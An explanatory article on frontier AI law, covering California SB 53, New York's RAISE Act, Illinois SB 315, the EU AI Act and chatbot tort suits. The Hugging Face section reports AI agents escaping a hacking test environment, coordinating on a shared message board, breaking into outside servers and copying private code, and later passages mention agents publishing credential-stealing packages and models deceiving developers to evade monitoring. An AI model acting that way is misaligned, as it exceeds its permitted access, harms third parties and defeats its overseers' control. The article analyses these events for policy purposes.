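# Can the public influence AI development through law when the rules are weak?

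## What law can do about an AI developer, and the rules now in force

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and make most decisions about them in private. The public has no vote on which models these companies train or when they release them, but it can turn to courts, regulators and legislatures. Since 2025, some legislatures have written rules specifically for these companies. People disagree about how much influence this gives the public. Some think existing law sets few limits on AI development, while others think it sets enough if enforced. Others campaign for new binding rules, and critics expect more government control to do more harm than good. The debate is mostly about American law because the largest developers and most of the lawsuits are in the United States.

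A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. Common law is the body of rules that courts build up by deciding cases, and it includes most tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the injured person can sue for compensation or a court order. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. Because that definition is imprecise, legislatures have used numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue.

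### Who can start a case, and what it can produce

Anyone who has suffered a loss can sue without an official's permission, usually in tort. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Under product liability law, makers and sellers are responsible for harm from a defective product or a missing warning, often without proof that they were careless. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. A private person can normally sue over one only if it harmed them differently from everyone else.

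A plaintiff who wins gets money, and sometimes an injunction. In federal court the plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A suit ordinarily has to wait until someone has been hurt or is about to be. A suit can also bring out information, since each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other once a judge lets the case go forward.

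A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything. These suits usually lead to injunctions and civil penalties, which go to the government and not to victims. Many cases settle, and a settlement can require a company to make changes that no statute specifies. California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200), for example, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general can seek penalties under it of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue under it only after losing money or property, and can get the money back or an injunction but no damages. Nobody can compel an attorney general to sue, but voters elect the attorney general in most states.

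Regulators get their powers from legislatures. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand records, bring a case, or accept a consent order, which is a settlement the company must obey for years. Some agencies can also write rules with the force of law. Members of the public can file a complaint, petition a federal agency for a rule, or comment on a proposed one, but the agency chooses what to pursue.

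A new statute can do more than any of these. It can set duties for a whole industry before anyone is hurt, attach penalties, and give private people a right to sue that the common law does not give them. Passing one requires a majority in each chamber of the legislature and, normally, the signature of a governor or president. This can take less than a year. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and enacted that September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

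In roughly twenty states, voters can also pass a statute themselves. Supporters collect signatures to put the proposal on the ballot, and it becomes law if a majority votes for it. California requires signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and its legislature cannot amend a statute passed this way without another public vote, unless the measure allows it. New York and Illinois, the other two states with frontier AI laws, do not let voters propose ordinary statutes this way, and the United States has no national referendum.

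Cities and counties can vote too, mostly on land use, so a local vote can block or delay a data center. Local governments have less power to regulate the models themselves. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running them as agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. According to a technical report OpenAI published later, the agents escaped the test environment on July 8 through a flaw in an internal software service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, and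 OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

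OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" in which agents took dangerous actions that no human directed. It is the best-documented loss-of-control incident so far, meaning that an AI system acted outside its developer's limits without human direction. OpenAI's technical report says that a monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue. OpenAI is the only source for that alert because METR's review concentrated on July 7 to 13.

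### The rules in force or enacted

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had passed no statute specific to the safety of frontier AI, though members had introduced bills and the president had issued executive orders. Three states have enacted laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives both dates. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

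The rules now in force are mainly disclosure laws. A developer has to publish its safety plans and report incidents, but the state does not set a level of safety it must reach. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further for the largest models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
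| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers above a computing threshold; heavier duties above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
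| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | The same, plus registration with the state | Framework and model reports, plus a yearly independent audit | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; for systemic risk, also testing, mitigation and security |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay" |
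| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency overseeing | European Commission, through its AI Office |

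The 10²⁶ threshold counts the operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months. A company that exceeds the threshold is a frontier developer in California and New York. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties, and the fines in both states, apply only to large frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

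SB 53, the model for the other two, centers on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

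A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages that risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the content, but failing to follow the published framework is a violation in itself. If a company promises that outsiders will test every model before wide internal use and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a fine, even though the statute did not require that promise. The company may change its framework, but it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

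A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the report. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

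The duty to report incidents depends on another definition. A "critical safety incident" in California is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or removal of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

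New York uses the same definition as California. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. Journalists and campaigners cannot get any of these reports through public-records requests, because incident reports are exempt. The public instead gets a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

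Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Illinois's law gives them none either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Someone injured by an AI system can still sue in tort, because the California and New York statutes leave existing remedies in place.

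SB 53 does give one group of employees a right to sue. Those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If the company retaliates, the employee can go to court and ask for an injunction immediately. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can award attorney's fees, and an injunction stays in force during an appeal.

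New York also has a standing regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services that is in charge of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, and large developers share the office's running costs.

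The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), can also write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DIGIT's registration portal is already open and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. A new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

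Illinois differs from other states in requiring annual independent audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer is complying. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Large developers must also publish their frameworks by January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely follow California's, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists whistleblower protection among the law's provisions.

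The EU Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

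A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the rules, including deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

The Commission decides whether to open a case under these provisions. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, a panel of independent scientists can send it alerts, and anybody who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The Commission can fine a provider and can also require it to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market.

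## The case that existing law sets few limits

The American statutes on frontier AI contain nothing like the European Commission's power to take a model off the market. People who think existing law sets few limits accept that an injured person can sue an AI company, just as they could sue any other company. But they object that most of the law applies only after someone is hurt, and that the rules that apply earlier let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

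Sharma's law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which proposes licensing AI engineers, says that even at its best, government "lacks the agility and expertise" to solve the problem alone. It says courts do little better, because plaintiffs "have had little success challenging technology companies." An MS NOW opinion piece discusses a woman's lawsuit alleging that the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of her without her consent, and says, "Our legal architecture is aging, and the cracks are beginning to show." Product liability law developed around products like power tools and cars, while a chatbot's output changes with every prompt. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that tort doctrines have adapted to new technology before, but that judges without technical training could steer AI development in ways nobody intended.

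### No approval before training or release

Millennium Post's *AI Beyond Regulatory Reach?* (2026) compares AI with medicines, which need clinical trials and approval before they are sold, and airliners, which need a certificate before they carry passengers. No American statute requires a frontier developer to get similar permission to train or release a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new model, but the developer may publish it on the same day as the model, and no official has to read it first. New York will require large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file, which is closer to registering a business than to getting a drug approved.

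Models that stay inside the company face less public scrutiny. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment it has made. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the law required no public report on it.

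Companies also decide for themselves whether to slow down. By March 2026 Anthropic had reworked a commitment not to build more powerful systems unless it had met specified safety conditions. According to Millennium Post, its senior leaders cited competitive pressure and the lack of binding regulation. Anthropic did not need any American regulator's consent to make the change.

### A published plan instead of a safety standard

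Shortly before SB 53 passed, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in *SB 53* (2025) as a "very light-touch approach" that "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reached them. If it published and followed that plan, the attorney general would have trouble finding a violation.

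California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training began and created a state board to help oversee them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor started out narrower, and legislators narrowed it further to satisfy opponents. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also took risk assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures.

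New York followed a similar course. Its legislature cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation will cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fines can add up because each violation counts separately, but a single $1 million fine is only 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

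### Who can enforce the duties

A Californian who discovers that a company skipped a test promised in its framework cannot sue over it, because only the attorney general can. If the attorney general does nothing, the duty goes unenforced, except where an employee has a retaliation claim.

The European Union has several complaint channels, but the one for the general public leaves out the rules on the largest models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only companies that build on a model and insiders such as engineers and contractors have a channel for those complaints, and the insiders can report anonymously. Other members of the public have no formal way to start a case about a frontier model's safety testing.

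### A definition that may miss the event

Regulators can act only on incidents they hear about, so their power to respond depends heavily on what companies must report. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but never adapted the definition of a serious incident.

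Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch applied that definition to the Hugging Face incident in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
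- serious harm to property or the environment

The agents did not injure anyone. Hugging Face does not so far count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining type of harm is damage to property, which in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied its private files, but they did no physical damage. On the wording alone, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

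The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model as a serious incident, and so does the code of practice that OpenAI signed. One example in the guidelines is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. They add that the EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording, and that this provision is meant to keep regulators informed about systemic risk. They find the Commission's reading compelling, and under it the incident was reportable. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

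The Act covers models on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it applies to models under development or used only internally. OpenAI's unreleased model drove most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, while the incident was under way. Sol's involvement is the clearest reason to apply the Act, because if only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the AI Office no report. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays Euronews reporting, specialists doubt that the Act covers tests before a model's launch, while a Commission official says it can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market.

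OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Commission officials said OpenAI told them before the public knew, as did Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI did not formally report an incident from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported it, according to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

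Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI's account of RubyGems would explain that omission even if the company were not reading the duty narrowly. Either way, OpenAI was the first to judge what counted as serious, and the AI Office learned of RubyGems without a formal report from the company. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. As of October, the Commission had not found a violation.

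California's definition would probably have missed the Hugging Face incident for different reasons. SB 53 covers intangible property, so stolen code could count as a loss, but only toward the $1 billion threshold. Loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The remaining category, deception of the developer, counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the break-in "likely did not qualify". The committee's analysis lists some of these harm requirements as concessions.

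Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to tell the state only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to hand over logs, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order an investigation. The quarterly summaries provide some further information, but they cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company that examines its internal models less closely has less to report. A California executive order has directed state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one.

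### Regulatory debt

In California, the state's emergency-management agency receives these reports. New York has put its AI office inside its financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a longstanding American habit of governing new technology through existing laws and agencies. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", a term the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the shortcuts that let a team ship software on time. Each new feature built on bad code takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild. A government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws that suit the technology.

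Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a general code for personal records that would ban secret databases and let people see and correct their own files. Congress wrote those principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. Later laws addressed one sector or scandal at a time. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, after a reporter published a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history. When companies began collecting data online in the 1990s, no general law covered them, so the Federal Trade Commission relied on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

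Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same thing with AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. So the government can hold back a model, but it did so with a law meant for something else, and the public had no formal role. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than a statute.

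The argument also applies to proposals for self-regulation. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry runs to police its own brokers. But FINRA enforces federal securities law and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A FINRA for AI would have no body of law to enforce and no agency above it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, though they accept that any single measure may be better than nothing.

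Their history supports the claim that the United States lacks a general regulator for technology. It is weaker support for the idea that each patch makes the next law harder to write, since Congress might have lacked the votes for a privacy law anyway. The incident definition is a better example. New York adopted California's, including its harm requirements, so closing the gap now takes changes in at least two states. New York's office can write rules, so it may be able to fix part of the problem without new legislation.

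### When the harm is bigger than the company

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful. If it expected to pay in full for the harm it caused, it would gain by taking any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so this no longer holds when the harm could exceed that amount. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

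Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its expected liability is $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a $3 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, a net gain to society of $2 billion. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, so a company that considered only liability would refuse to pay for it. The share of the risk a company bears depends on its worth compared with the harm, whatever the probability. The same company would bear a hundredth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. Its shareholders keep the profits if nothing goes wrong and can lose only what they invested.

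Insurance could in theory restore the incentive. In the example above, an insurer covering the full trillion dollars would have to charge at least $10 billion, so the developer would pay for the whole risk in advance and could lower its premium by taking precautions. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and one that covered the full loss would need to be able to pay a trillion dollars. SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance.

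The argument applies only to extreme harm. Most harm that AI systems have caused so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, is small relative to the wealth of the companies responsible, so the threat of damages can be a full deterrent. A large parent company also has more to lose, such as Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, which is worth more than $1 trillion. Executives have reasons besides liability to avoid a catastrophe, which could ruin their reputations or kill them. The calculation shows that damages alone give a company too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which SB 53 is meant to address.

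Some legal scholars still prefer liability to regulation. *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, an abstract published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that legislators will not agree on how dangerous AI is, and that companies can capture the agencies that license them. Damages don't require such agreement because they depend on harm that has already happened. The abstract proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Legislators would have to enact much of that, so the argument does little to show that existing law is strong.

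### What a published plan can do

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that a safety plan stops being voluntary once a company publishes it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore advises technical staff at AI companies to press for specific promises, such as sending the state a detailed report within 30 days of each internal risk assessment. A company that breaks its plan while publicly claiming to follow it could face penalties for both the breach and the false statement.

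But a company can rewrite its framework, and enforcement gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The statute does not require specific commitments, so an employee who wants one in the framework has to persuade the company to include it.

The plans may matter more as evidence. If someone injured by a model sued for negligence, the framework and the transparency reports would show which dangers the company foresaw and which precautions it thought necessary. If the company skipped one of those precautions, a jury could treat that as a sign of carelessness, though that alone would not settle the case.

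Other parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) create records that a plaintiff could ask for. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and it must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, unless a report accuses one of them. Directors who received such a report would find it hard to claim they did not know of the danger. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests to the state, but SB 53 does not protect the developer's own copies from a plaintiff's demand for documents. SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, so courts have had little time to decide how much weight these records carry.

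## The case that existing law is enough if it is enforced

Plaintiffs are already suing without waiting for SB 53 to produce evidence. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. The plaintiffs rely on laws much older than chatbots. Some people think the public needs little more than those laws and officials willing to use them.

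Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, argues in an op-ed that AI executives talk as though no laws applied to their work. She says tort, consumer protection and criminal law already cover how they build and release models, and that enforcers should immediately hold executives accountable for the Hugging Face break-in.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a market-minded version of the argument, tracing a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. Legislators who write rules for a new technology have to guess where it is going, and the largest companies are best placed to shape those rules. Judges avoid this guesswork because they apply general rules about fraud, negligence and contract to disputes over things that have already happened.

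The policy analyst Dean Ball, usually a critic of American tort law, gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. In the lawsuits over suicides, families and their lawyers have made sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, one of their main complaints. Ball points out that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 1047 mentions sycophancy, despite the enormous effort that went into both.

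Few of these people think existing law is enough by itself. Khan also wants Congress to require testing of advanced systems and to consider breaking up the largest companies. Ball wants a statute to guide judges in applying tort law to AI. Dickinson comes closest to thinking existing law is enough, but even he allows for legal changes that are "rare, modest, and general."

### Negligence

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that frontier developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk.

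To decide whether a company breached that duty, judges and juries consider expert opinion, industry practice, and whether the company broke a safety statute.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness and that the company could have foreseen that kind of injury. If a criminal used the model, the company can argue that the crime was the real cause, but this usually works only if the company could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies publish warnings about the misuse of their own models, so they would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Even so, some judges have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability was undesirable.

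Damage normally means physical injury or harm to property. Someone who has only lost money usually cannot recover it through a negligence claim.

In 2024 van der Merwe and his colleagues imagined a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does serious damage. They thought the company could plausibly be liable. The Hugging Face break-in two years later began in much the same way but did much less damage. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless about containment, though it would have to persuade a judge that copied files and cleanup costs count as harm to property. Criminal law fits the incident less well, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents.

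The largest group of negligence cases over a single event comes from Canada. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. Families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have filed 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

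The plaintiffs say that OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that newer suits allege public relations officials overrode those employees, which OpenAI disputes. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven cases, adds that the shooter opened a second account and that the company again did nothing.

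If a jury believed all this, breach would not be hard to show, but duty would be. People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California makes an exception for psychotherapists, who must act to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, and the husband of one victim wants the court to apply the same duty to OpenAI. OpenAI replied on November 18 that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

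OpenAI also disputes that the shooting was foreseeable. It says that the shooter's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in Northern California, has set a hearing for December 17 on OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. If she keeps the cases and decides that OpenAI had no duty, a jury will never consider how the company handled the warning.

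### Product liability and the Garcia case

Under California's product liability law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A chatbot's design might be defective if it keeps talking when a child describes a suicide plan, and its maker might also be liable for failing to warn users about emotional dependence.

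These rules apply only to products. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that in the few decided cases, courts most often held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first over a death in which a judge was asked whether a chatbot is a product.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. She alleges that a chatbot used sexually suggestive language with him and asked whether he had a plan for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

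Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product liability did not apply to a service or to ideas. Its brief, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), compares the suit to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, but not where they arose from the ideas the characters expressed. She also kept Google in the case. Moody's explains in an analysis for insurers that Google could be treated as the maker of a component because Garcia had alleged that the underlying language model was built at Google and made the app defective. This matters to frontier developers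 because many other companies build products on their models.

Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open for later in the case. Some accounts overstate the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarizes it as a finding that the outputs are not protected, and a headline at the time read *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

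The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial, so nobody proved that the design was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. A judge who considers a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the model, GPT-4o, encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from talking to his family, offered to help with a suicide note and gave him technical advice about the method. They also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not stop them (Fortune, 2025).

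OpenAI has answered that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Ball notes that Adam often got around the safeguards by telling the model he was writing fiction. A jury could find that this workaround shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, or that a company should expect a teenager to try it.

The Raines sued for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and they want the court to order age verification, parental consent and controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, refusals that users cannot get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Ball calls this a request for public policy, and it goes further than anything SB 53 requires of a chatbot. One family's lawsuit could set rules for all of ChatGPT's users that the legislature never voted on.

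The case is still far from that. In January 2026 a judge ordered it to proceed together with twelve others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the newest plaintiffs lives in Lebanon, where his 15-year-old son died in April 2026. A central question in all the cases is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

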